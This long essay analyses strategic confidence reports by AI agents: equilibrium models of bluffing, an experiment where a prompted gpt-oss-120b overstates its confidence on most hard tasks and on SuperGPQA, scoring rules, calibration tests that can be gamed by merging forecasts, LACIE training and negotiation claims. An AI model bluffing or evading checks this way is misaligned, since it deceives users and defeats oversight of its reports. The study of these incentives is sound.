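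How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much it loses when it fails. Suppose two thirds of agents are able, and able agents draw easy tasks 80% of the time while less able ones draw them 20% of the time, so 60% of tasks are easy. Half of the agents are honest, and the other half are strategic and always bluff. Strategic agents then produce 19 of every 22 failures that follow a "high" report, so one such failure lowers the user's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 14%. It also lowers her belief that the agent is able from 67% to 48%. Another "high" report from this agent would give her a 56% chance of success, so she stops delegating to it. A success after a "high" report raises her belief that the agent is able to 85%, but slightly lowers her belief that it is honest, to 47%, because strategic agents report "high" more often than honest ones.

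A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff and collect the current fee, at an 80% risk of losing the next one, or it can report "low", forgo the current fee and keep the user's trust. It bluffs every time if it values the current fee more than 80% of the next one.

In equilibrium, a more patient agent bluffs on 52% of hard tasks. If it always bluffed, the risk would outweigh the fee, and if it never did, bluffing would carry no risk. At 52%, one failure leaves the user indifferent between trusting the agent again and not. She then forgives just enough failures to keep the agent indifferent between bluffing and telling the truth. If the current fee is worth half as much to the agent as the next one, she forgives 37.5% of failures. She forgives a larger share if the agent is even more patient, but the bluffing rate stays the same.

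| Agents that are honest | Success rate behind a second "high" after a failure, if all strategic agents bluff | Hard tasks on which a patient strategic agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 60% | 57% | 69% |
| 70% | 59.8% | 98% |
| 80% | 64% | 100% |

When at least about 71% of agents are honest, the user attributes enough failures to bad luck that she keeps delegating after a failure. Strategic agents then bluff every time, however patient they are. A good general reputation for honesty therefore makes bluffing safer for each dishonest agent. If the user instead trusts agents so little that a strategic agent loses the next fee after reporting "high", even when it succeeds, the agent bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

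### Claims that nobody checks

The user sees how well the agent performs a task only if she delegates it, so if she decides against delegating after a "low" report, she never learns whether the report was accurate. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep the failure off its record by persuading her not to delegate. If all other strategic agents bluff, a "low" report even makes the agent look honest.

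In related models, this kind of checking can do serious damage. *The Confidence Game* describes Ely and Välimäki's example of a mechanic whose customers can learn about him only by hiring him. His desire to look good can lead them to stop hiring him altogether. In a model by Camara and Dupuis, an expert leans towards advising against action because inaction reveals less about the expert's ability. A better initial reputation can also make the expert less credible.

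A strategic agent that understates its confidence on an easy task gives up a fee it would probably have earned honestly, unless the user takes "low" to be at least as good a sign as "high". Honest agents usually prevent the user from reading the reports that way. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and honest agents have 60 of each. They report "high" on their 60 easy tasks, while strategic agents can report "high" on at most 40 hard ones, so a "high" report is still more likely to come from an easy task. If honest agents have only 30 of each, up to 70 "high" reports can come from hard tasks, and "high" can become a sign of a hard task. Understating therefore requires the user to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest, whatever the fee or the reward. Even then, strategic agents also overstate, because they report "high" on some hard tasks as well as "low" on every easy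 one.

### A language model in the agent's role

The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they described the game, told the model that it was a strategic, able agent, and asked it to maximise its total payoff. They also gave the model its true chance of success on the task, either 85% or 15%, so a false report could not come from misjudging the task. The 100 situations they tested differed in the user's beliefs about the agent and in how much the first round counted. In each situation, the model faced an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times.

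The agent reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If half of its tasks were hard, its "high" reports would be right 60% of the time instead of 85%, and its reports would have only about a quarter of the resolution of honest reports.

The 56% bluffing rate comes from a prompt that made the model work out its expected payoffs before choosing. Under four other prompts, which gave it less information about the game or asked for less calculation, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. The rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, though the model bluffed on most hard tasks under all five.

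The next table compares the model's behavior with the equilibrium when the user would act on a "high" report. The first round has a high weight when the equilibrium is to bluff every time, even if one failure would destroy the user's trust.

| Effect of a failure | Weight on first round | Model's bluffing rate | Equilibrium rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User still trusts the agent | low | 59% | 100% |
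| User still trusts the agent | high | 75% | 100% |
| User stops trusting the agent | low | 56% | 57% |
| User stops trusting the agent | high | 69% | 100% |

The averages in the third row nearly match by coincidence. The equilibrium rates in that row's average range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%. The model also bluffed less when the future mattered more, even where it would have lost nothing from a failure.

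The model's mistaken estimates explain much of this caution. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a "high" report, it put the chance at 68% on average. Where its reputation was safe whatever happened, it expected only 44% of the next fee. When its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. If this diagnosis is right, a model that predicted the user better would bluff more.

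### Confidence on real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, once outside the game and once as part of it, and could now state any confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
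| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers given at 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The doubling of overconfidence is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because nearly two thirds of the increase came from a 6.1-point fall in accuracy and the rest from a 3.5-point rise in stated confidence. The researchers could not identify why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, lifted a length limit or dropped the instruction to reason.

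The halved gap does not by itself show that the reports became less informative either, since Speaker C's gap was also about half of A's and a listener who knew C's habit lost nothing. The accuracy of the most confident answers is better evidence. Reports of 0.90 or above made up 69% of answers outside the game and 73% inside it. Splitting the answers into this group and the rest gives a resolution of 0.045 outside the game and 0.015 inside it. Recalibrating the two groups could not restore the difference. Part of the loss occurred because the model stopped making finer distinctions at the top of its scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0.

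### How much of the loss a careful user can avoid

*The Confidence Game* also estimates how much the reports would cause a naive user to lose, compared with a sophisticated user who knows how often strategic agents bluff. For example, their losses differ in a final round with the payoffs above when half of the agents are honest and the rest always report "high".

| User's average payoff per task | 60% of tasks easy | 30% of tasks easy |
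|---|---|---|
| Does everything herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All agents honest | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Half of agents bluff, naive user | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Half of agents bluff, sophisticated user | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When 60% of tasks are easy, honest agents would raise the user's payoff by 0.18, and bluffing removes 0.08 (44%) of that gain. A sophisticated user does no better than a naive one here, because she can't tell which "high" reports are bluffs and her best choice is still to delegate every task reported "high". When only 30% of tasks are easy, the naive user ends up 0.05 worse off than with no agent. The sophisticated user avoids that loss by doing every task herself, but she still misses the 0.09 gain that honest agents would have provided.

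By the same accounting, applied to the model's measured bluffing rates over two rounds, the naive user lost 68% of what she would have gained from honest agents. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the strategic reports no longer contained, so even a sophisticated user would lose about 48% of the possible gain. This unrecoverable share of the loss rose with the honesty the user expected, from 59% when she thought one agent in ten was honest to 95% when she thought nine in ten were. A sophisticated user who expects honesty has little reason to reject "high" reports, so she acts much like a naive one.

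A higher share of able agents reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. If all agents were strategic, a naive user would do better without them unless more than 64% were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the gain from honest reporting. Knowing that agents bluff can also leave a user worse off if she misjudges how able they are. Once more than 73% were able, a user who knew about the bluffing but kept the wrong beliefs about ability did worse on average than the naive user, because she turned down too many good offers.

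These losses are calculated, because no user took part and the model never played a second round. The calculation assumes that every strategic agent bluffs in the second round, where 66% of the naive user's loss arises. It also assumes that less able agents report the same way as the able agent. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that it was less able, so this second assumption makes the estimate somewhat too high.

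The experiments also provide little evidence of how often agents bluff unprompted. They used one model, and the prompt asked it to maximise its fees and told it that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. A model rewarded for engagement during training might behave differently without such a prompt. The simulated user knows the rules, updates her beliefs perfectly and considers only the current round. A user who looked further ahead might delegate some doubtful tasks to test the agent, which would make it harder for the agent to avoid being tested by reporting "low".

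### When people judge the adviser

People penalise confident errors if they can see them, as experiments by Sah and colleagues showed. Feedback can also make people more careful with an AI adviser. *The Confidence Game* describes a pilot study by Doula and colleagues with 180 participants, in which feedback on each item and a personal score roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. For every item, those participants learned whether the assistant was right. A user who sees results only for the tasks she delegates would have less evidence of its accuracy.

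People find it hard to judge an adviser's skill from its accuracy. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) describes a laboratory test of reputational cheap talk. A reporter received private information about an uncertain event and sent a message to an evaluator, who used the message and the actual outcome to assess how well informed the reporter was. Reporters often misreported even when truth-telling could have been an equilibrium. A later version of the paper (Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) adds that reporters were more truthful when the event was harder to predict, as the theory implies.

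The evaluators struggled to learn how reporters behaved. They reacted more strongly to a message's accuracy when reporters were more likely to misreport, although in theory they should have reacted less strongly. For example, if 80% of failures are network faults, a log reader that always blames the network will be right 80% of the time, however poor its logs are. An evaluator who takes those successes as a sign of skill rewards the log reader for ignoring its evidence. When computers with fixed rules replaced the human evaluators, reporters learned to adapt to them. They told the truth when the event was highly uncertain and the computer treated their messages as truthful.

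In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate their advice turns out to be, not by the advice itself. That works when the outcome is hard to predict. When one outcome is far more likely than the other, rewarding accuracy alone also favours the safe answer, so evaluators need to check whether the expert did better than someone who always gave that answer. In the same article, Ottaviani warns that expert advice is less valuable and less trustworthy when a firm already has accurate information. A log reader that correctly names the rarer cause has shown more skill than one that repeats what its partner already believed.

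## Penalties and scoring rules for misstated confidence

A bad reputation hurts a speaker only if the speaker expects further business and its partner finds out how its claims turned out. A designer who controls an agent's pay or training can instead attach a penalty to every report. Whether that keeps the reports useful depends on what the penalty measures and on what else the agent stands to gain.

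### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Suppose the log reader receives a penalty of (r − y)², where r is the confidence it states and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its private confidence p is accurate, its average penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on r, so the log reader does best by stating r = p. If its private confidence is 70%, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.25 when it states 90%.

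Other penalties for error can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and y, the log reader would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Any agent more than 50% confident would minimize its expected loss by reporting 100%.

Under the squared penalty, an honest speaker that believes a claim has probability p of being true expects a score of −p(1 − p), which traces a U-shaped curve as p goes from 0 to 1. A speaker that always says 70% expects a score of −0.49 + 0.4p, a straight line that touches the curve at p = 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else, so it does worse than an honest speaker whenever its belief isn't 70%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) explains that a rule is proper exactly when every possible report gives a line that touches a convex curve in this way.

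The argument assumes that the speaker cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for such a speaker may not be proper for one that dislikes risk. Suppose a speaker earns 1 − (r − y)² and its utility is the square root of what it earns. If its private confidence is 90%, it does best by saying about 83%, because it then loses less if the answer is wrong. The paper credits Fang and colleagues with the remedy of adjusting the payment for the speaker's attitude to risk, which here means paying the square of the score.

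### A speaker that gains from a higher number

Now suppose that the log reader also gains λ per unit of confidence it states, perhaps because a client takes its numbers at face value and pays more for surer answers. Its average payoff is

λr − (r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Raising the reported confidence r slightly adds λ per unit to the agent's gain and 2(r − p) per unit to its penalty, where p is its actual confidence. These are equal at r = p + λ/2, so the best report is that value or 1, whichever is smaller. With λ = 0.2, an agent that is 70% sure reports 80%, and every agent that is more than 90% sure reports 100%.

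A listener who knows λ can recover an agent's actual confidence from any report below 100% by subtracting 10 points. It can't do this for a report of 100%, which may come from an agent that is 91% sure or from one that is certain. The table shows how this loss of information grows if p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

| λ | Private confidence of agents that say 100% | Accuracy of "100%" claims | Share of resolution left |
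|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% and above | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% and above | 75% | 87.5% |
| 1.6 | 20% and above | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | everyone | 50% | 0 |

If the designer multiplies the penalty by k, the exaggeration shrinks to λ/(2k). A heavier penalty makes the stated confidence more accurate but never fully removes the exaggeration. It preserves information mainly by keeping agents' reports away from the top of the scale.

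These figures are only an illustration, because the agent in them gains from the number it states even if the listener ignores it. An agent that wants to be believed gains only if the number changes what the listener thinks.

### Exaggeration that deceives nobody

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added a cost of misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that nearly every speaker claims more than the truth. The cost may come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. A sophisticated listener corrects for the exaggeration, so the speaker gains nothing from it on average. The speaker still exaggerates because a listener who expects inflated claims would believe too little if the speaker told the truth.

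The λ example can be adapted to such a listener. The speaker now gains λ per unit of the listener's belief, and pays the same squared penalty. Let e be the amount that a speaker adds to its private confidence p. To pass for a speaker that is slightly surer, it must raise its report by 1 + e′ times the difference in private confidence, where e′ is the rate at which e grows with p. Each extra unit of belief earns λ and costs 2e(1 + e′), so in equilibrium

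2e(1 + e′) = λ.

A speaker with no confidence states 0, since the listener can't infer a lower confidence. As the speaker's confidence increases, e rises towards λ/2. With λ = 0.2, e is 9 points for a speaker that is 14% sure and almost exactly 10 points for any speaker above about 36%. The speaker that is 70% sure still says 80%, as it would to a naive listener, but this listener correctly infers 70%.

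Speakers with p near 100% can't claim more than 100%, so they all say "100%". More of them do so than before, because saying it raises the listener's belief. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, everyone above about 84% says 100%, and the listener takes that to mean 92%. A speaker at 84% is indifferent between saying 100% and saying 94%, which the listener would read as 84%. The 8 extra points of belief are worth 0.016 to the speaker, which equals the added penalty for the larger exaggeration.

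Even so, the reports keep more than 99% of the resolution of honest ones. With cheap talk alone, a speaker that always wants to be believed more conveys nothing about a single claim, so a modest penalty can make its reports far more informative. Kartik's speaker, like Crawford and Sobel's, wants the listener's action to be only somewhat higher than the truth warrants. In that model too, less confident speakers send distinct, inflated messages and the most confident ones pool. Kartik finds that some pooling remains however large the penalty for lying, though reports approach full honesty as the penalty grows.

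### Penalties for miscalibration

Scoring each report against its outcome penalises vague reports as well as exaggerated ones. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) instead study a penalty that depends only on the gap between a stated probability and how often such claims come true. They tested one such claim by the property website Redfin, which labels a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

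A speaker can avoid this penalty without revealing all it knows. Suppose 25 of 100 repairs would work and the log reader knows which. The log reader earns 1 for each repair the listener adopts, and the listener adopts only repairs that are at least 50% likely to work. With no penalty, the listener adopts nothing, because the log reader would recommend every repair. Suppose instead that the log reader loses k for each success its claims predict beyond those that occur. It can say "50%" for the 25 working repairs and 25 others, and "0%" for the remaining 50. All these claims are calibrated, so it avoids the penalty.

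The listener must limit how many "50%" repairs it adopts, or the log reader will make even more "50%" claims. One more would bring the total to 51, which implies 25.5 successes when only 25 of the repairs work, and would add k/2 to the penalty. With k = 1, the listener can therefore adopt at most half of the "50%" repairs, and the log reader earns 25. It would earn the same by recommending only the 25 working repairs, which is also an equilibrium at this penalty. With k = 2, the listener can adopt every "50%" repair, so the log reader earns 50 from vague claims and still only 25 from honesty. The stronger penalty therefore increases the reward for vagueness. The listener gains nothing from the "50%" claims because it breaks even on repairs that are 50% likely to work.

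Guo and Shmaya prove that, for a class of distance measures, at least one of the best equilibria for a speaker promoting a product is always calibrated, and the speaker's best payoff never falls as the penalty rises. With a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler distance, the best equilibrium is not calibrated. Their own version of the example also has a miscalibrated equilibrium at k = 1, in which the log reader says "100%" instead of "50%" for the same 50 repairs and incurs a penalty of 25, while the listener adopts all of them. The "100%" claims are exactly as informative as the "50%" claims, but they overstate their accuracy by 50 points.

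In Kartik's model, a very high penalty for misstatement makes the speaker disclose almost everything it knows, because it can avoid the penalty only by stating exactly what it knows. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a very high penalty lets the speaker commit to claims that are accurate but incomplete.

### What a speaker can do while passing a calibration test

A listener who sees many outcomes can check calibration directly. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models a listener who compares each stated probability with how often the event has followed it. As long as the average gap stays within a margin that shrinks over time, the listener treats the forecasts as accurate. Otherwise, the speaker receives a heavy penalty for that round.

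A calibration test checks whether events happen as often as forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who reports these probabilities passes the test in the long run. So does one who sorts a mix of both kinds of day into two groups, forecasting 60% for a group in which it rains on 60% of days and 40% for a group in which it rains on 40%. A forecaster who reports 100% and 0% instead fails. Jain and Perchet prove that a speaker who passes the test can merge the true probabilities into coarser forecasts in this way, but can't make them more extreme.

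Merging can greatly benefit the speaker. In the earlier example, half of the speaker's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 20% chance. The speaker would have liked to commit to praising all its good answers and three quarters of its poor ones. It can pass a calibration test by saying "60%" for those answers and "20%" for the rest, because both labels are accurate. The table assumes that the listener adopts any answer stated at 60% or more and is right 60% of the time on its own.

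| | Honest reports | Merged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the listener adopts | 50% | 87.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.1225 | 0.0175 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| Listener's accuracy | 75% | 60% |

A speaker can pass a calibration test while leaving the listener no better off than if it had ignored the speaker. Jain and Perchet show that, for a broad class of stable random processes, a speaker that knows the true probabilities and only has to pass the test can earn as much in the long run as one that commits in advance to how it will report.

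One application is to a financial platform that profits when users spend time looking for further information. The platform knows whether the market has a 5% or a 95% chance of a good day. For suitable payoffs, it does best by saying 15% or 85% instead, and giving the forecast on the wrong side of 50% one time in nine.

Jain and Perchet cite a result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can stay calibrated against any sequence of events, so passing a calibration test doesn't prove expertise. The listener could instead ignore calibration and learn from its own payoffs which actions work best, but this doesn't necessarily help. Against one common class of learning rules, the informed speaker can earn at least as much as under the test, and sometimes more.

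The Brier scores in the table do show the difference. If a designer pays the speaker according to the score, merging can reduce the speaker's pay. A listener who only runs a calibration test imposes no such penalty.

### Cancelling the speaker's stake

A scoring rule deters misstated confidence only if the penalty outweighs what the speaker gains from the decision. Suppose a naive listener adopts any answer stated at 60% or more, and the speaker earns a fee of 1 for each adopted answer and pays 10 times the squared penalty. A speaker whose actual confidence p is below 60% gains by saying "60%" if the expected extra penalty, 10 × (0.6 − p)², is less than 1, which is true whenever p is above about 28%. Heavier penalties narrow this range, but a speaker just below 60% always gains by saying "60%".

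Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The forecaster's total payoff then equals the score, so an honest forecast is best. In his example, a mayor is choosing between a park and a rented banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster she consults is related to the hall's owner, so she deducts whatever the forecaster gains from her choice. In the fee example, the designer would deduct 1 every time the listener adopts an answer.

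The designer has to know the stake. If the fee could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and the designer deducts 1, a stake of up to 0.1 remains in either direction. Speakers with the larger fee say "60%" if their private confidence is above 50%, and speakers with the smaller fee, who now lose if their answer is adopted, understate any confidence up to 70%. Boutilier proves limits of this kind for any number of decisions. The remaining misreports do limited harm because they occur where the listener is almost indifferent. Here, the listener loses at most 10 points of accuracy by adopting an answer that is 50% likely to be right instead of its own at 60%.

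The speaker also has to agree to the deduction. If it expects the listener to adopt its answer anyway, it may prefer to say nothing and keep the fee. To guarantee that the speaker takes part, the designer might have to pay it as much as its favourite decision is worth to it. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts who want roughly what the decision maker wants, who have little at stake, or whom the decision maker can require to forecast. An agent's owner can impose the scheme on it, but a counterparty in a negotiation usually can't.

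### Forecasts that determine which outcome the listener sees

Boutilier assumes that the outcome, like the weather, becomes known whatever the mayor decides. But if the listener never tries a repair, nobody learns whether it would have worked. This problem can make a speaker lie even if it has no stake in the decision. Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of it.

Suppose the log reader believes that one repair has a 60% chance of working and another has a 10% chance. The listener tries whichever has the higher stated chance and applies the squared penalty to that forecast alone. If the log reader is honest, the listener tries the better repair and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the log reader says the better repair has a 5% chance and reports the other honestly, the listener tries the worse one and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The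 log reader gets a lower expected penalty by steering the listener to a repair with a 90% chance of failing, because it can predict that repair's outcome with more confidence.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show that a strictly proper rule requires the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance. The listener could try the repair with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other repair 10% of the time, then divide each penalty by the probability of choosing the repair it tried. Both forecasts then count equally on average, whichever repair looks better, so the log reader has no reason to lie. With this randomization, however, repairs succeed 55% of the time instead of 60%.

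Chen and colleagues also consider asking the expert only for a recommendation. If the log reader earns 1 whenever its recommended repair works, it will recommend the better one, but the listener won't learn how likely that repair is to work. To learn this, the listener can add the squared penalty and pay y − (r − y)². An honest report then earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for the better repair and 0.01 for the worse one. The log reader gains by recommending the better repair and reporting its true chance of success.

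Penalties and scoring rules don't help the user in *The Confidence Game*, because she can't score a "low" report on a task she keeps for herself and can't set the agent's rewards. The designer could still change the agent's objective by training it differently.

### Training a speaker with a listener in mind

An early method, LACIE, rewarded a speaker for its effect on a listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, built the training data as follows:

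1. A language model, Mistral-7B, gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in words.
2. A program replaces the answer itself with a placeholder, so that what remains is mostly tone, hedges and supporting detail.
3. A second copy of the model, acting as the listener, estimates how likely it is to accept the answer. The researchers count any estimate above the median, 0.66, as acceptance.
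4. The researchers rank the responses. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects share the top rank. A right answer that it rejects comes next, and a wrong answer that it accepts comes last.

They used about 14,000 pairs from this ranking to train three models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 3, to favour the better response in each pair. On new questions, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance estimates rose by an average of 20.7 points and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. The rise in AUROC means the models' wording became more informative, since making every answer sound equally cautious would have left AUROC unchanged.

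The automatic test used the same listener as the training, so the models might have learned only that listener's quirks. A test with people makes this less likely. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The trained models hedged more when unsure, sounded more authoritative when right, and said "I don't know" more often when likely to be wrong.

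Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a speaker that benefits from acceptance only when it is right, so its interests match the listener's. They did not test a speaker that gains whenever it is believed. A speaker that earned a fee for every acceptance would rank an accepted wrong answer above a rejected one, the reverse of the ranking that taught the models to hedge. The training also teaches a model which tones and details persuade a listener, so a model that later gained from being believed might use them to get wrong answers accepted.

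### Rewarding calibrated confidence by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use a proper scoring rule directly as the reward, but scoring only confidence can favor wrong answers, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If its best answer is 60% likely to be right, reporting 60% confidence brings an expected squared penalty of 0.24, while giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence brings no penalty. Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer fixes this, since the best answer then earns 0.36 on average and the absurd one still earns nothing.

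The debaters that Zhu and colleagues trained do not seem to have exploited the loophole, since their accuracy rose slightly even in the stage that rewarded only the confidence score. But none of those agents gained from persuading the others, and the comparison of weighted votes in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) had no listener to persuade. Success in these settings is therefore weak evidence of success with a model that earns a commission.

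Ordinary training may already reward models for sounding sure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work that found models were worse calibrated after training on human feedback and attributed this to reward data that penalized hedging. If a reward rises by λ per unit of stated confidence and the designer adds a squared penalty with weight k, the model still does best by overstating its confidence by λ/(2k). If the preference for confident wording can be measured, the designer would do better to subtract it from the reward, as Boutilier's mayor subtracts the forecaster's stake.

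Someone can also introduce a fee after training by deploying the model to sell a service. The model in *The Confidence Game* had its exact chance of success and still reported high confidence on most hard tasks, so teaching a model to estimate its accuracy isn't enough to make it report that estimate. That model had not been trained with LACIE or Zhu and colleagues' method. Running the same game with a model before and after such training would show whether it still reports its confidence honestly when exaggeration earns money.

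## Claims of strength in negotiation

A negotiator can rarely fine its counterparty for a false claim and often can't check the claim afterwards, because when a dispute settles, nobody learns who would have won at trial. Negotiators may express confidence about their chance of winning if talks fail, the value of their best alternative to a deal, or the quality of what they are selling. These claims may include a probability ("We have a 90% chance in court") or not ("I have a better offer elsewhere" or "this car will last five more years"), but they all support a demand for better terms. Claims about winning or about alternatives are attempts to make the speaker's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, look tougher than it may be.

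### A settlement example

Suppose a software supplier's database update brought down a shop's payment system, and the shop claims 100 from the supplier. An AI agent negotiates for each side, and a trial would cost each side 10. The shop's agent knows whether the shop's chance of winning is 70% (a strong claimant) or 40% (a weak one), but the supplier's agent does not.

| Claimant's chance | Claimant expects from trial | Supplier expects to lose at trial | Settlement that splits the savings |
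|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 40% | 30 | 50 | 40 |

A trial wastes 20, so both sides can gain from settling, whether the claimant is strong or weak. If the supplier knew the claimant's chance of winning, they might split the savings and settle at 70 for a strong claimant or 40 for a weak one. A weak claimant would gain 30 by passing for a strong one, and a strong claimant wants to be recognised as strong. Both therefore say "I am sure to win", and the supplier learns nothing, as with any speaker that always wants to be believed. Saying "70%" instead would be no more credible, because a weak claimant can say that too.

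When claims of strength convey no information, disputes that could have settled go to trial. Suppose half of claimants are strong and the supplier makes a single final offer. All claimants would accept 60, but only weak ones would accept 30. Strong ones would refuse 30 and go to trial, which would cost the supplier 80. Offering 30 therefore costs the supplier 55 on average, which is less than 60, so it offers 30 and half of all disputes go to trial. It would offer 60 if it thought the claimant was at least 60% likely to be strong, but no statement can persuade it of that.

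### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the supplier offers 45 and any refusal leads to a trial. A strong claimant refuses because it expects 60 in court, and a weak one accepts because it expects 30. Refusing therefore reveals that the claimant is strong, which its words could not do, because a weak claimant would lose 15 by refusing. But by then the talks are over, and the two sides can no longer use the information to avoid a trial.

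If talks can continue, a refusal reveals much less. A supplier certain that it faced a strong claimant would raise its offer to 60 rather than lose 80, and a weak claimant expecting this would also refuse 45. In equilibrium, weak claimants refuse two thirds of the time, so 60% of refusals come from strong ones. The supplier is then indifferent between raising its offer to 60 and cutting it to 30, and chooses each option half the time. A weak claimant therefore gets 45 on average by refusing, the same as by accepting.

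A refusal now raises the supplier's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning only from 55% to 58%, while an acceptance lowers it to 40%. Overall, the supplier gets a fifth of the resolution that honest reports would give it. A quarter of all disputes still go to trial, and the equilibrium depends on these trials because every weak claimant would refuse if refusing carried no risk of one.

Other costly acts can also stand in for claims, but only if they are harder for a weak claimant than for a strong one. If the two sides split the savings, being recognised as strong is worth 30 to a weak claimant but only 10 to a strong one, which can get 60 at trial anyway. The weak claimant would therefore pay any fee that the strong one would. But if a favourable expert report costs 5 with good evidence and 35 with bad evidence, only the strong claimant will buy one.

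In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) find a similar pattern in messages of reassurance between rival groups. If sending the message requires too little sacrifice, hostile groups copy it, and if it requires too much, nobody sends it. Messages that require no sacrifice carry no information in their basic model, but even a very small sacrifice makes them somewhat informative if its size differs between hostile and peaceful groups.

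Proof is even better. The shop's agent could show the supplier the server logs. If the supplier could verify them, they would settle the matter without a trial. But a party loses some kinds of strength by proving it has them.

### Fearon's argument about war

The political scientist James Fearon made the best-known argument of this kind about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why rational leaders fight when war destroys value they could have divided. In his example, two states are bargaining over 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from war, so any peaceful division that gives each more than 30 is better for both. If each is certain it would win, each expects 80, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. The same is true whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%.

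The same arithmetic applies in court. If a claimant is 70% sure of winning and the supplier puts the claimant's chance at 40%, they won't settle, because the claimant won't accept less than 60 and the supplier won't pay more than 50.

Fearon argues that such disagreement can't be the whole explanation. A rational party knows that its opponent has information it lacks, so it should distrust its own estimate, and both sides could gain by sharing what they know. He points to a similar shift in research on litigation, where early studies explained trials by the parties' differing expectations and later ones traced those expectations to private information about the strength of a case. He argues that the parties don't share their information because each side also wants good terms, and can get them by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight.

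In one model of conflict between states, one state can announce which interests it would fight for before another decides how much to take. If making the announcement carries no penalty, the second state takes the same amount whatever it hears, at least in equilibria where it doesn't choose at random. If it took less after a tough announcement, every state would make one. The announcement therefore doesn't change the risk of war.

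In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was sincere. A few days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was certain to be "some blustering" from St. Petersburg.

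Fearon's other main case is a state that could not safely prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army. But Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made the plan fail. An AI negotiator has the same difficulty if its strength lies in a legal argument the other side could prepare for, or in a rival offer it must keep confidential.

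States can make their claims credible by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making it politically damaging at home to back down. Other states can learn from these acts because a less determined state would hesitate to take them. Some work because they create a real risk of war, so a state may have to make war more likely to show that it is serious. Fearon notes that repeated dealings in similar situations can also change the result, because a state can then build a reputation.

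### When it pays to admit keenness

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) concluded in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that non-binding talk can convey how keen a party is to trade if sounding keen worsens the price that party gets but makes a deal more likely.

Suppose a buyer values an item at either 100 or 60. The seller has no use for it, but half the time she has another customer who will pay 55. The buyer doesn't know whether she has one. The buyer says "keen" or "not keen". Both sides then write down a price in secret, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. After "keen", both write 70. After "not keen", the buyer writes 50, and so does the seller if she has no other customer. If she has one, she writes a price the buyer would never pay and sells to the other customer.

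| Buyer's value | Average gain from saying "keen" | Average gain from saying "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 |

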